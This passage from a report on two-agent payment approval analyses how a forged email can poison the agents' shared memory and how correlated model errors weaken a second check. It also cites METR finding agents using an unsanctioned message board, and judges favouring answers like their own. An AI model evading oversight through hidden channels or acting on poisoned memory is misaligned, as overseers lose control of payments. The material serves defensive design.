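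The results on contradictions matter most for bank details. The researchers wrote 200 pairs of conflicting entries, and the service detected only 98 of the conflicts. A separate check for duplicates had rejected many entries before the service could compare them, partly because conflicting statements often differ by only a word or two. In the 90 cases where the service accepted both entries, it always marked the older one as outdated.

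If the forged number is already in memory, the duplicate check might reject the employee's correction, because the two entries for the supplier would differ only in the account number. If the genuine number is there first and the service accepts the forged one, it marks the genuine number as outdated, because it is designed to treat the later entry as current. That is usually sensible for an address or a delivery date, but for bank details the company needs a rule about who may replace an entry. The initiator shouldn't be able to do so based only on an email.

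Margalit and colleagues built MemClaw and tested it with a single customer account. They reported its faults, which makes the results more credible, but other services may behave quite differently.

### The evidence for "memory contagion"

Stored entries might also pass on an agent's habits and preferences. Ding and colleagues report "memory contagion", in which an evaluator's bias spreads through shared memory to later agents, with no safe level of contamination. The original study supports a much narrower claim. If the broader claim were generally true, a few careless approvals in memory could make every later approval more careless.

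In *Memory Contagion*, Liu (2026) had a model write four answers to each question. An evaluator that favoured long answers picked one to store in memory. Another agent then answered new questions with access to that memory. Liu compared its results with those of an agent whose memory came from an unbiased evaluator, and measured the effect as the distance between the two sets of evaluator scores, where zero means no effect.

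With an older DeepSeek chat model, the distance was 13.18 over three runs (95% confidence interval 9.05 to 21.10). This figure is hard to interpret because Liu defines the evaluator's scores as running from 0 to 1, and two sets of scores in that range can't be 13 apart. When a model summarised the entries before storing them, the distance fell to 2.03, presumably because summaries shorten long answers.

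The effect was zero with two newer models, DeepSeek V4-Pro (three runs) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (one run). Liu also tested an evaluator that preferred answers citing authorities, which seems closer to an approver that trusts official-looking letters. That preference didn't spread in any of 15 controlled runs. An earlier run had shown a large effect, but Liu couldn't reproduce it. The "no safe level" claim means that Liu found an effect at every contamination level tested, the lowest being 20% of entries.

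So this evidence gives little reason to expect one agent's style of judgement to spread to another through memory. Hagag and colleagues' memory comparisons were similarly mixed. But a model that isn't affected by the length of stored answers may still use the account number in a stored note. Agents have memory so that they can use facts from it, and better models may do this more reliably.

### Removing a false entry

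Deleting the note may not be enough once the company learns that the March email was a forgery. Ding and colleagues write that a deleted fact can survive in logs, summaries, search indexes and other agents' memories. They cite tests by Jung and colleagues in which memory systems scored 3% on a task that required them to update the entries that depended on a changed one. For instance, the initiator might have used the March note to write a summary of the supplier's payment history, where the approver could find the forged account number in June.

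The company therefore has to search for the account number itself in everything either agent can read, including the supplier record. It should also find every payment approved since March that relied on the number, because each of those approvals may now be in memory as evidence that the account is genuine.

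## Checking whether the two agents make the same mistakes

Suppose the company has made every repair described so far. No single person or program can act as both agents, the payment system calls the approver directly, and the approver looks up the records itself. Another $48,000 invoice arrives, this time with the correct bank account. The supplier's contract caps the price at $40,000 including delivery, but the clause is badly worded, and the initiator reads it as allowing another $8,000 for delivery. The approver fetches the contract from the legal department's files, misreads the clause in the same way and releases the payment. The contract is genuine, so tracing its source would not reveal the mistake.

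Two agents are more likely to misread a request in the same way if they run on the same model, or if a developer wrote both prompts from one template. The value of the second check depends on how often the approver and the initiator get the same requests wrong.

### The formula for a joint miss

Let p be the share of bad requests that the initiator submits, and q the share that the approver would approve if it saw all of them. Let X be 1 when the initiator misses a bad request and 0 when it doesn't, and let Y be the same for the approver. Both agents miss when XY = 1, and the average of XY is pq plus the covariance of X and Y. The covariance is the correlation r multiplied by the two standard deviations, which are √(p(1−p)) and √(q(1−q)). Therefore

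P(joint miss) = pq + r√(p(1−p)q(1−q))

If each agent misses 5% of bad requests, the square root is 0.0475. With r = 0, 0.25% of bad requests get past both agents. With r = 0.6, 3.1% do (0.0025 + 0.0285), which means the approver misses 62% of the bad requests that the initiator missed.

| Correlation r | Bad requests that pass both agents | Share of the initiator's misses that the approver also misses |
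|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 24% |
| 0.4 | 2.2% | 43% |
| 0.6 | 3.1% | 62% |
| 0.8 | 4.1% | 81% |
| 1 | 5% | 100% |

An approver that stops 95% of bad requests when tested alone may stop only 38% of the bad requests it receives in use, because the initiator has already held back the ones that both agents can easily recognize as bad.

Two agents' misses can be highly correlated even if the agents share only the work. Suppose one bad request in ten is hard, and each agent has a 50% chance of missing a hard one and never misses an easy one. Each agent then misses 5% of bad requests. Even if they decide separately on every request, both miss 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5% of bad requests, ten times the figure for r = 0. The correlation is about 0.47.

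More generally, if the agents decide separately on each request, the joint miss rate is pq plus the covariance, across requests, of their chances of missing. The covariance is negative when the approver is good at the requests the initiator finds hard, and the joint miss rate is then lower than pq. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which discusses models that build and test software, credits Littlewood and Miller with a theory in which this can happen if the two methods differ in the right way.

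The formula covers only bad requests. An approver that refuses every payment has q = 0 but is useless, so a company also has to count the genuine invoices the approver refuses.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, the finished programs all run on the same input, and the system uses the majority's answer. Software engineers once hoped that programs written by different teams would fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

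Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that read radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set could have removed the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million further cases and compared the results with those of a program they had good reason to trust.

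Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the cases, including six that never failed. Yet on some inputs eight programs failed at once, which would almost never happen with programs this reliable if their failures were independent. Knight and Leveson therefore rejected the independence model at the 99% confidence level. Ganssle, who edits a newsletter on embedded software, quotes their conclusion on his blog.

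An unclear specification probably doesn't explain much of this, because the researchers had already rewritten it to remove ambiguities found in an earlier experiment. They suspected that some parts of a problem are harder, and that people working alone make the same mistakes on the hard parts, for instance at the limits of a permitted range. When they asked the students which parts had been most difficult, the answers were surprisingly similar.

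Much the same can happen when a company has two teams write the agents' prompts separately from one payment policy. Both teams may misunderstand the policy's rule on delivery charges, even if neither has seen the other's work. Knight and Leveson also pointed out that some earlier experimenters had assumed an answer was correct whenever two programs agreed, so they couldn't have noticed a shared mistake. A company makes the same assumption if it counts every payment that both agents approved as correct.

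Some supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence for software that must almost never fail. Payment agents are easier to assess, because an agent that misses 5% of bad requests will produce plenty of failures in a test of reasonable size.

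### How often language models err together

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) did a similar experiment with language models as the programmers in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems in five programming languages. If one program fails 4 of 10 tests and another fails 5, they would share 2 failures on average by chance. On an average problem, 65.9% of program pairs shared significantly more failures than chance would produce, rising to 71.8% on tests of extreme or unusual inputs. Letting five programs vote raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given.

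Nogueira and colleagues' calculation treats all tests as equally hard, so some of the overlap in mistakes comes from difficult tests rather than from similarity between the models. The cause doesn't matter for a payment, because a bad request gets through if both agents miss it for any reason.

They also read about 650 of the faulty programs. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of the failures came from the same misconception. Different explanations in two agents' logs may therefore not be a sign of independent judgement.

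Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied many more models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Across three sets of answers, they counted how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a question wrong.

- On a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, with 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions, pairs chose the same wrong option 42% of the time. Random choice among the wrong options would give 13%.
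- On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the figure was 60%, against 33% for random choice.
- In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. There the researchers correlated the models' departures from human ratings. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation was about 0.65.

The 60% from Kim and colleagues measures how often two models agree when both are wrong. It can't be used as r in the joint-miss formula, because r depends on how often they are wrong together. An approver that can only approve or refuse always "agrees" with the initiator when both miss. The résumé task is closer to judging an invoice, but if the human ratings were debatable, two models could depart from them in the same way without either being wrong.

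Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built their measure on an older one called error consistency. It starts with the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, c_obs, and the share that chance would give, c_exp:

error consistency = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

If the two models have the same error rate, this equals the r in the joint-miss formula. Goel and colleagues' version, called CAPA, also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives each option.

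One study used CAPA to compare 130 models on two sets of hard questions. It sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern. On HELM, when both models in a pair were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they chose the same wrong option about 13 percentage points more often.

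Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite for programming, where the strongest models had the most distinctive failures. They suggest that weak models share simple errors that strong ones avoid. The studies also use different measures, and faulty answer keys could explain part of the pattern on multiple-choice questions. If the key is wrong, two good models will both give the true answer and be counted as making the same mistake. So it isn't clear whether replacing both payment agents' models with better ones would raise or lower r, although it should lower p and q.

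Different models' errors also overlap heavily in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Leaving out questions whose answers the models might have seen in training barely changed the average correlation.

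In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. This figure is more relevant to payments than the vote is, because a single refusal can stop a payment, although letting any of 15 approvers refuse would also block many genuine invoices. All 15 models were wrong on the remaining 1.6% of questions, which would almost never happen if reasonably accurate models failed independently.

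### Models that check their own answers

When one model runs both agents, the approver checks work that the same model produced. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared this arrangement with checks by related and unrelated models. The study tested 37 models on nine sets of problems, including mathematics, logic puzzles and factual questions. The checking model saw the problem and the answer, reasoned about them, and marked the answer correct or incorrect.

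Lu and colleagues judged each pair by its verifier gain, the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. Suppose the initiator drafts 100 payments, of which 90 are proper. The approver accepts 88 of the proper ones and 5 of the 10 bad ones. Of the 93 payments it accepts, 94.6% are proper, so the gain is 4.6 percentage points. An approver that accepted everything would have a gain of zero, even though 90% of its decisions would be correct.

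Models gained least from checking their own answers, somewhat more from checks by other models in their family, and most from checks by models in other families. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers that they or a model from the same family had written. Among pairs from different families, the more alike the two models' solutions were, the more wrong answers the checker accepted and the smaller the gain.

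Part of the reason may be that newer models already check their work as they go, which leaves fewer mistakes for a second check by the same model to find. Lu and colleagues searched the answers for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

Checks helped most in mathematics and logic, where confirming an answer can be much easier than finding it. They helped less with factual questions, where the checker needs the same knowledge as the solver. Checking that an invoice adds up is presumably like the mathematics and logic tasks, while interpreting a badly worded delivery clause is probably closer to the factual questions.

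Panickssery and colleagues (2024) reported that models recognise and prefer their own summaries, which suggested that models also favour their own writing because it is their own. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) weakened this claim considerably by repeating four earlier studies with an added comparison. Wherever a model's own answer was wrong or inferior, the model also judged a similarly poor answer from another model, and the paper compared how likely it was to vote for each. On average, the model's uncertainty about the question accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference.

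Some preference for a model's own answers remained. On one set of open-ended questions, Gemma 2 9B favoured its own inferior answers by 23 percentage points more than another model's. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) also cites several studies that found a preference for models from the same family. Roytburg and colleagues' main finding is that a model that can't solve a problem is also bad at spotting wrong solutions to it, whoever wrote them. So if the payment approver can't interpret the delivery clause, hiding the initiator's identity won't help.

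Even when the judge and the author are different models, the judge may favor an author that makes similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark answers from 39 models without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions, 51% to 41%. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that these are correlations, and nobody has shown that making a judge less similar to the author, without changing the judge's abilities, would remove the effect.

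### A new role, a new prompt, a fresh context or another vendor

The easiest change is to tell the same model that it is now an approver. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) gives some evidence on this by comparing single judges with arrangements in which some models proposed verdicts and another audited them. When one small model played every role, the error consistency between the audited verdicts and those of the single judge they replaced was 0.65, and replacing the judge gained 3 points. When a larger model proposed verdicts and the small one audited them, error consistency fell to 0.34 and the gain rose to 10 points.

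If two payment agents each missed 5% of bad requests, the approver would miss 67% of the bad requests the initiator missed if r were 0.65, and 37% if r were 0.34. These figures are only illustrations, because the study covers just six arrangements and two judges. A role description can still change what an agent does, as An and colleagues found when they attacked agents that differed only in their roles, but a new title doesn't give the model any new knowledge of contracts.

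Rewriting the prompt seems to help slightly. Nogueira and colleagues asked for programs in three ways: a plain instruction, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. Groups of five programs written with one prompt style achieved 42% of the gain that independent programs would have given, and groups with mixed styles achieved 44%. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models estimated unknown quantities over several runs. The runs used different versions of the prompt in some cases, and differences between runs accounted for at most 11% of the variation in six models' errors.

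These experiments varied how the prompt posed a task, but not the task itself. A company could instead have the approver answer a different question, such as which clause of the contract permits a separate delivery charge. That may work better, though these experiments didn't test it. Writing the two prompts separately also keeps a developer from copying a mistake from one to the other, although both prompts could still repeat a mistake in the policy.

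An approver with a fresh context starts a new conversation without the initiator's reasoning, so that reasoning can't influence it, but the model is still the same. In the estimation study, errors in repeated answers from one model correlated at 0.906, compared with 0.591 for answers from different models. Thirty answers from different models were equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones, and by the same formula, thirty from one model are equivalent to about 1.1. Lu and colleagues' checkers also saw only the problem and the finished answer, and the newer models still gained very little from checking their own answers. A fresh context is worth using to protect against hidden instructions and misleading notes, but it probably does little about shared misreadings.

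Of the four changes, using another vendor's model has the best evidence. In Nogueira and colleagues' experiment, groups of five programs from a single model captured 24% of the possible gain, while groups from at least two models captured 44%. The estimation study and Lu and colleagues' comparison also support using a different model.

But a model's vendor is a poor guide to how different the model is. After Kim and colleagues adjusted for accuracy, pairs of models from the same company chose the same wrong option on HELM only about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs. One model from Google and one from Writer, another AI company, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. The estimation study found no clear difference between same-family pairs and other pairs. In the fact-checking study,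 an auditor from Google's Gemma family shared at least as many errors with the Qwen judge as a Qwen auditor did.

Lu and colleagues' result is compatible with this, partly because their families don't correspond to vendors. They counted Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as separate families, although Alibaba makes both. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* attributes the overlap between vendors to training on much of the same public text, sometimes starting from the same base models, and testing against the same benchmarks. Switching vendors is therefore worth trying, but a company can't assume that the switch has lowered r.

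### The "Team of Rivals" figures

*If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes a financial analysis system with more than 50 agents. Some agents write code, and others, called critics, can reject it. Writers and critics run on models from different vendors, so that a critic may notice errors that a writer would miss because of its training. The researchers claim that the system catches over 90% of errors before a user sees them.

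The claim rests on 522 sessions with real users. In 130 of them, the first result passed every check. The code and chart critics dealt with 344 of the remaining 392 sessions, or 87.8%. A final critic dealt with 7 of the 48 still left, and users rejected the other 41, or 7.9% of all sessions.

Vijayaraghavan and colleagues model the layers as independent and multiply 0.75, 0.122 and 0.854 to get 0.078, which they say matches the observed 7.9%. The match is not evidence of independence, because the three numbers are 392/522, 48/392 and 41/48, which cancel to 41/522 whether or not the critics make the same mistakes. The final critic caught only 14.6% of the errors that reached it, which could mean that the layers share weaknesses or that the last errors were harder or of a different kind.

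The 90% figure has other weaknesses. The researchers counted a session as containing an error if a critic rejected something, and they had no way to tell how often a critic rejected good work. A wrong result counted as a success if the user accepted it without noticing the error. The researchers never ran the same system with writers and critics from one vendor, so the effect of using different vendors is unknown. They work for Isotopes AI and were testing its system.

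In a separate comparison on one reconciliation task, a single model was right in 6 of 10 runs and the full system in 18 of 20. With so few runs, the difference could be due to chance, or it could come from the full system's retries and specialised agents. When asked to verify its work in five runs where it had been right, the single model switched to a wrong answer in three.

One of their examples does resemble the work of payment agents. The system extracted data from nine invoices, and a critic noticed missing invoice numbers, dates and totals and sent the work back. That's useful, but an empty field is easy to see, and ordinary software could reject it. Catching such errors is little evidence that a critic from another vendor would have caught the misread delivery clause.

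### Choosing between a better approver and a more different one

A company that can't find an approver that is both accurate and weakly correlated with the initiator has to weigh accuracy against correlation. The joint miss rate can't exceed the approver's own miss rate, q, because a request that the approver catches doesn't get past both agents. Suppose the initiator misses 5% of bad requests. An approver on a stronger model from the same vendor misses 2%, so at most 2% get past both agents, whatever their correlation. An approver from another vendor misses 5%. If its correlation with the initiator is 0.3, about 1.7% get past both, less than the stronger model's 2% maximum. If the correlation is 0.4, about 2.2% do, so the stronger model is safer.

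*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) argues that when models answer as a group and their errors are correlated, a less accurate model can be the better addition, but adding more models stops helping beyond a certain point. If their errors were independent, the best group would contain the most accurate models. In Nogueira and colleagues' tests, no combination was more reliable than the best single model, GPT-OSS, which produced fully correct programs 98% of the time, compared with 97% for the strongest pair.

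A difference of 0.1 in r can therefore determine which approver is better, and published averages aren't precise enough to settle this for a particular pair, so the company has to estimate r on its own payments. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends measuring the correlation again after every model update, since a vendor can change the mistakes either agent makes even if the company changes nothing.

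## Testing the pair and measuring how far it is independent

A company can find out how often its own two agents make the same mistakes by giving both of them requests that it knows to be bad. But if one administrator can release the $48,000 alone, it matters little how rarely the agents err together. The reviewer should therefore establish who controls what before measuring anything. The assessment has four steps:

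1. List what each agent relies on and mark everything they share.
2. For each shared item, ask whether someone who controlled it could get a payment released without anyone else's help.
3. Give both agents the same known bad requests and count the joint misses.
4. Change one shared item at a time and count again, to find out which one causes the joint misses.

### What engineers mean by dependent failure

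Safety engineers do much the same. ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, requires an analysis of dependent failures (ISO, 2018). According to Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*, failures are dependent if the probability of their occurring together "cannot be expressed as the simple product of the unconditional probabilities". The two payment agents' misses are therefore dependent if their joint miss rate differs from pq.

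exida's *ISO 26262 Independence and Related Terms* explains that dependent failures come in two kinds. In a common cause failure, one event makes several components fail, as when a forged letter deceives both agents. In a cascading failure, one component fails and thereby makes another fail, as when the initiator misreads an account number and the approver relies on its summary.

Under the standard, two components are independent if no failure of either kind leads to an outcome that a safety goal requires the design to prevent. For the payment agents, the goal is that no bad payment goes out. If both agents ran in one data centre, a power cut would stop them both, but no money would leave, so this common cause wouldn't count against their independence.

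The standard also defines a weaker property, freedom from interference, which rules out only cascading failures. An approver that ignores the initiator's notes and reads the email directly may have this property, but the forged letter can still deceive both agents. A vendor that says its agents "can't interfere with each other" therefore hasn't claimed that they are independent.

### The dependency table

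*Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) is a study of safety equipment at Norwegian oil and gas facilities. It distinguishes the root cause of a failure from the coupling factor that lets the same cause reach several components. The forged letter is a root cause, and the inbox that both agents read is a coupling factor. A company can list what its agents share, though not every possible forgery.

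Here is how the table might look for the company in our example after it had given each agent its own blueprint, stored the credentials on different servers and removed the developer who owned both blueprints, but changed nothing else.

| Item | Initiator | Approver | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Own blueprint, credential on the orchestrator's server | Own blueprint, credential on treasury's server | No |
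| Administrators | Agent ID Administrators, deployment pipeline | Agent ID Administrators, deployment pipeline | **Yes** |
| Orchestrator | Payables workflow | Payables workflow | **Yes** |
| Runtime | Orchestrator's server | Treasury's server | No |
| Inputs | Emailed invoice and letter | Emailed invoice and letter, purchase order | **Yes, for the bank details** |
| Memory | Supplier notes | Supplier notes | **Yes** |
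| Prompt | Company template with the initiator's role | Company template with the approver's role | **Yes** |
| Model | One vendor's model | The same model | **Yes** |

The reviewer should fill in each cell from configuration files, permission records and the text the agents actually received, because the people who built the system may remember the original design but not later changes. Different names in two cells don't prove that the items are separate, since two servers may, for example, use the same file system.

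Checklists from safety engineering suggest further rows. Eclipse S-CORE's *DFA failure initiators*, from an open-source project for vehicle software, covers shared libraries, shared configuration data, and development by the same people or by people from the same social and cultural background. A reviewer could record who wrote each prompt and who explained the payment rules to the writers. In the checklist, a shared library counts only if both a feature and the mechanism that protects it use it. By the same reasoning, the reviewer can leave out a calendar tool that plays no part in either agent's decisions. Eclipse S-CORE rates every item "Medium", so the list doesn't help a reviewer decide what to fix first.

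IEC 61508, a general safety standard for electronic control systems, has a checklist of 37 questions. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat (2024), in *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation*, added 33 more. Several questions on the extended list fit the payment agents with little change:

- Do different people maintain the two channels, at different times? For the agents, this means different people editing the two prompts.
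- Did the designers of the two channels work without communicating?
- Do the connections between the channels carry only what testing and voting need? An initiator that sends the approver its reasons for paying would fail this one.

Under IEC 61508, engineers turn the answers into a number called β, the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with others. A company shouldn't calculate β for its agents this way, because IEC (2010) describes the method as one for hardware-related failures, and Govardhan Rao and colleagues found no explanation of how the standard's scores were chosen.

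Even for hardware, the usual β values can be too low. Hauge and colleagues reviewed about 12,000 maintenance reports from six installations and recommended a β of 12% for shutdown valves and 20% for fire dampers, where an industry handbook gave 5% for both. The checklists are useful for deciding what to examine, but the company has to measure how strong the dependence is.

### Looking for one item that can release a payment

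The second step is a small version of fault tree analysis, in which engineers start from an unwanted event and work backwards through the combinations of causes that could produce it. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) describes the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's handbook, by Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981), as the leading technical source on the method. A cut set is a combination of causes that together produce the event, and it is minimal if all of them are needed. *An Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis* treats minimal cut sets as the main qualitative result of the analysis.

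Here the unwanted event is that the payment system sends $48,000 to a thief. It needs a draft and a release. Suppose there are only three possible causes: a dishonest administrator who can act as both agents (a), theft of the initiator's credential (i), and theft of the approver's credential (t). Then

payment = (a or i) and (a or t) = a or (i and t)

The minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that defeat the separation, are {a} and {i, t}. The administrator can defeat it alone, but a thief needs both credentials. When the two agents shared a blueprint, i and t were the same theft, so one stolen credential was also enough. Adding the second blueprint removed that single-element cut set but left {a}.

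A reviewer can find the single-element cut sets without drawing the whole tree. For each shared row of the table, the reviewer asks whether control of that item alone would release the payment.

**Administrators.** Yes. An Agent ID Administrator can act as both agents, and so can whoever controls the deployment pipeline.

The orchestrator alone can probably get an action both drafted and approved. It can tell the initiator what to draft, but the approver might still refuse. The reviewer can check by having a test orchestrator send the approver misleading instructions. If the approver gives in even occasionally, the reviewer should conclude that the orchestrator can get approval, because it can ask again after a refusal.

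**Inputs.** Yes, if the letter is convincing. The approver's only evidence for the new account comes from the sender.

The risk from memory depends on where the initiator gets account numbers. If it takes them from the supplier notes, someone who can edit only those notes could enter a false number and redirect payment of the next genuine invoice, and the approver would find that the numbers matched. If it always copies them from the invoice, that person would also need an invoice with the false number.

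**Prompt.** Yes. Someone who can edit the template can change what the initiator drafts and what the approver accepts.

**Model.** Hardly anyone outside the vendor could deliberately control the model. The more likely problem is a type of invoice that the model misreads in both roles. You can't tell how common such invoices are by inspection, so this row can't be completed until the test has been run.

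The orchestrator needs its own place in the analysis, as an example from Hauge and colleagues shows. During a fire, several emergency shutdown valves closed too slowly. All of them drew power from one hydraulic unit, which probably still had air in its lines after an overhaul, although the problem looked like a common fault in the valves. Hauge and colleagues say that analysts should ideally model such a unit as a separate source of failure. A company that only estimated how often each agent errs would leave out the orchestrator, just as an analysis of the valves alone would have left out the hydraulic unit.

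The reviewer should also check how independent each pair is. If one team runs both the orchestrator's server and treasury's, one employee may be able to steal both credentials, and {i, t} offers less protection than it seems to. The search covers only what the reviewer has listed, so it would have missed the unsanctioned message board that METR found OpenAI's agents using.

This company has several single points of failure, so the separation between its agents is nominal, whatever the results of an accuracy test. It is still worth testing how often both agents misread the same genuine contract, because fixing the problems with the administrators, pipeline and prompt wouldn't reveal that.

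### Five hundred bad requests

A company can't count joint misses from its ordinary records, because a joint miss looks like any other approved payment. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for systems with several agents, found that failed runs often finish without any error signal and that people found some mistakes only by reading the output. Models used as judges also disagreed about what had gone wrong, even when they were given the right answer. The reviewer therefore needs test requests for which people have already decided the correct outcome.

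Reid and colleagues recommend such a test in their guidance on risk analysis for multi-agent systems. In their example, five fraud-detection agents built on one model are all given the same mix of legitimate transactions and unfamiliar frauds. They suggest measuring how similar the agents' outputs are and treating high similarity as a warning. For payments, counting missed frauds directly is better, because two agents that correctly refused every fraud would also give very similar answers.

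Suppose the company prepares 500 bad requests, including forged changes to bank details, wrong amounts, duplicate invoices, charges for goods that never arrived and charges that a contract doesn't allow. The reviewer runs them on a copy of the payment system that can't move money, with each agent configured exactly as it will be in use. The reviewer also resets the shared memory after every request so that one test can't influence the next.

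The approver normally sees only the drafts that the initiator submits, so somebody has to prepare drafts for the requests that the initiator rejects. The reviewer can use a simple program to write plain drafts for all 500 requests, without the initiator's comments, so that the approver judges every request on the same terms. The reviewer can then rerun the requests that the initiator passed, this time with the initiator's notes attached. If the approver misses more of them than it did with the plain drafts, the notes are causing cascading failures.

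The invented results are as follows.

| | Approver approves | Approver refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator submits | 32 | 28 | 60 |
| Initiator rejects | 18 | 422 | 440 |
| Total | 50 | 450 | 500 |

The initiator misses 12% of the bad requests and the approver misses 10%. If their misses were independent, about 500 × 0.12 × 0.10 = 6 requests would get past both, but 32 do. The standard deviation under independence would be about 2.2, so chance can't plausibly explain the difference.

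The approver misses 32 of the 60 bad requests that the initiator submitted, or 53%. With only 60 requests to go on, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 41% to 65%. Of the 440 that the initiator rejected, the approver misses only 4%. The joint-miss formula, rearranged, gives the correlation:

r = (0.064 − 0.012) / √(0.12 × 0.88 × 0.10 × 0.90) ≈ 0.53

The correlation and the 53% look the same only by coincidence. The 53% is easier to use because it is the share of the first agent's errors that the second agent misses, which is what a finance director would ask about.

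Without an approver, 60 of the 500 bad requests would have led to payments. With this approver, 32 do, and with an equally accurate but independent one, about 6 would. This approver therefore prevents nearly half of the bad payments, which may well justify its cost, but a company that assumed it was independent would expect it to prevent 90%.

Whether 53% is low enough is a business decision, and the company should set its limit before seeing the results. If it had required the approver to miss no more than 20% of what the initiator missed, this pair would clearly fail, since even the lower end of the interval is 41%.

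A company that hasn't yet run the test needs a cautious assumption. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), which proposes having several models certify an action together, treats the correlation between models of one family as high, up to 1, unless calibration evidence shows otherwise. It also defines the correlation separately for each domain of work, so a figure from supplier invoices can't be used for payroll.

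The test should also include genuine requests, to measure how many the approver wrongly refuses. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), which examines whether fixed rules and model-based checks fail independently, uses both dangerous and benign actions.

### Why the approver has to see all 500

Running the approver only on the 60 requests that the initiator passed would take fewer tests. The miss rate would still be 53%, which is a fair estimate of how the approver performs in use. But the reviewer couldn't tell whether the approver was weak or dependent, because an approver that missed 53% of all bad requests, regardless of the initiator's mistakes, would give the same result.

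A weak approver needs a better model or clearer instructions. The approver in our example is quite accurate, missing only 10% overall, but it needs to differ more from the initiator. Live records have the same gap because they contain no approver decisions on requests the initiator rejected.

Testing the approver alone on all 500 requests would give only the 10%. To get both figures, the reviewer has to run both agents on the same requests and record each agent's result on each request.

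### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a different pair has no joint misses in 300 bad requests. If its true joint miss rate were 1%, the chance of seeing none would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

When a test produces no joint misses, the 95% upper confidence limit on the joint miss rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of requests. A test of 300 requests without a joint miss therefore rules out a rate much above 1%, but a rate of 1% or a little less remains quite possible. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the company would need about 3,000 requests without a joint miss.

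These have to be different requests. Running 100 requests three times provides less evidence than running 300 different ones. Changing the names and amounts on ten invoices to make 300 also provides less evidence than using 300 separate invoices. Reid and colleagues recommend repeating each simulation because models vary from run to run, and repetition does give a better estimate of how likely the agents are to miss a particular request.

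Agents may also perform better in a test than in use. Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate from a simulation by a safety factor, which should be larger when the simulation doesn't closely resemble the real work. They don't say how large, so the company has to use its judgement. If the test finds no failures, the company should multiply the upper limit of 1% rather than the observed rate, because zero multiplied by any factor is still zero.

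### Changing one shared item at a time

The first test shows that the two agents miss the same requests, but not why. They share an email, a prompt template, a memory and a model, and any of these could be the cause. To find out, the reviewer changes one item for the approver, runs the same 500 requests, and restores it before changing the next.

*Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (2026) uses this approach for checks that run just before an agent acts, varying the model and the source of evidence independently. It cites a proof by Bara that someone who sees only the checkers' reports can't tell real corroboration from several reports based on the same piece of evidence. A reviewer who wants to know why the agents agree therefore has to change the model or the evidence, because reading their verdicts more carefully won't reveal the cause.

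Continuing the invented example, the 32 joint misses might change like this.

| Change to the approver | Joint misses removed | New joint misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, second run | 4 | 3 | 31 |
| Separately written prompt | 7 | 4 | 29 |
| Another vendor's model | 11 | 5 | 26 |
| Bank details from the supplier record | 25 | 2 | 9 |

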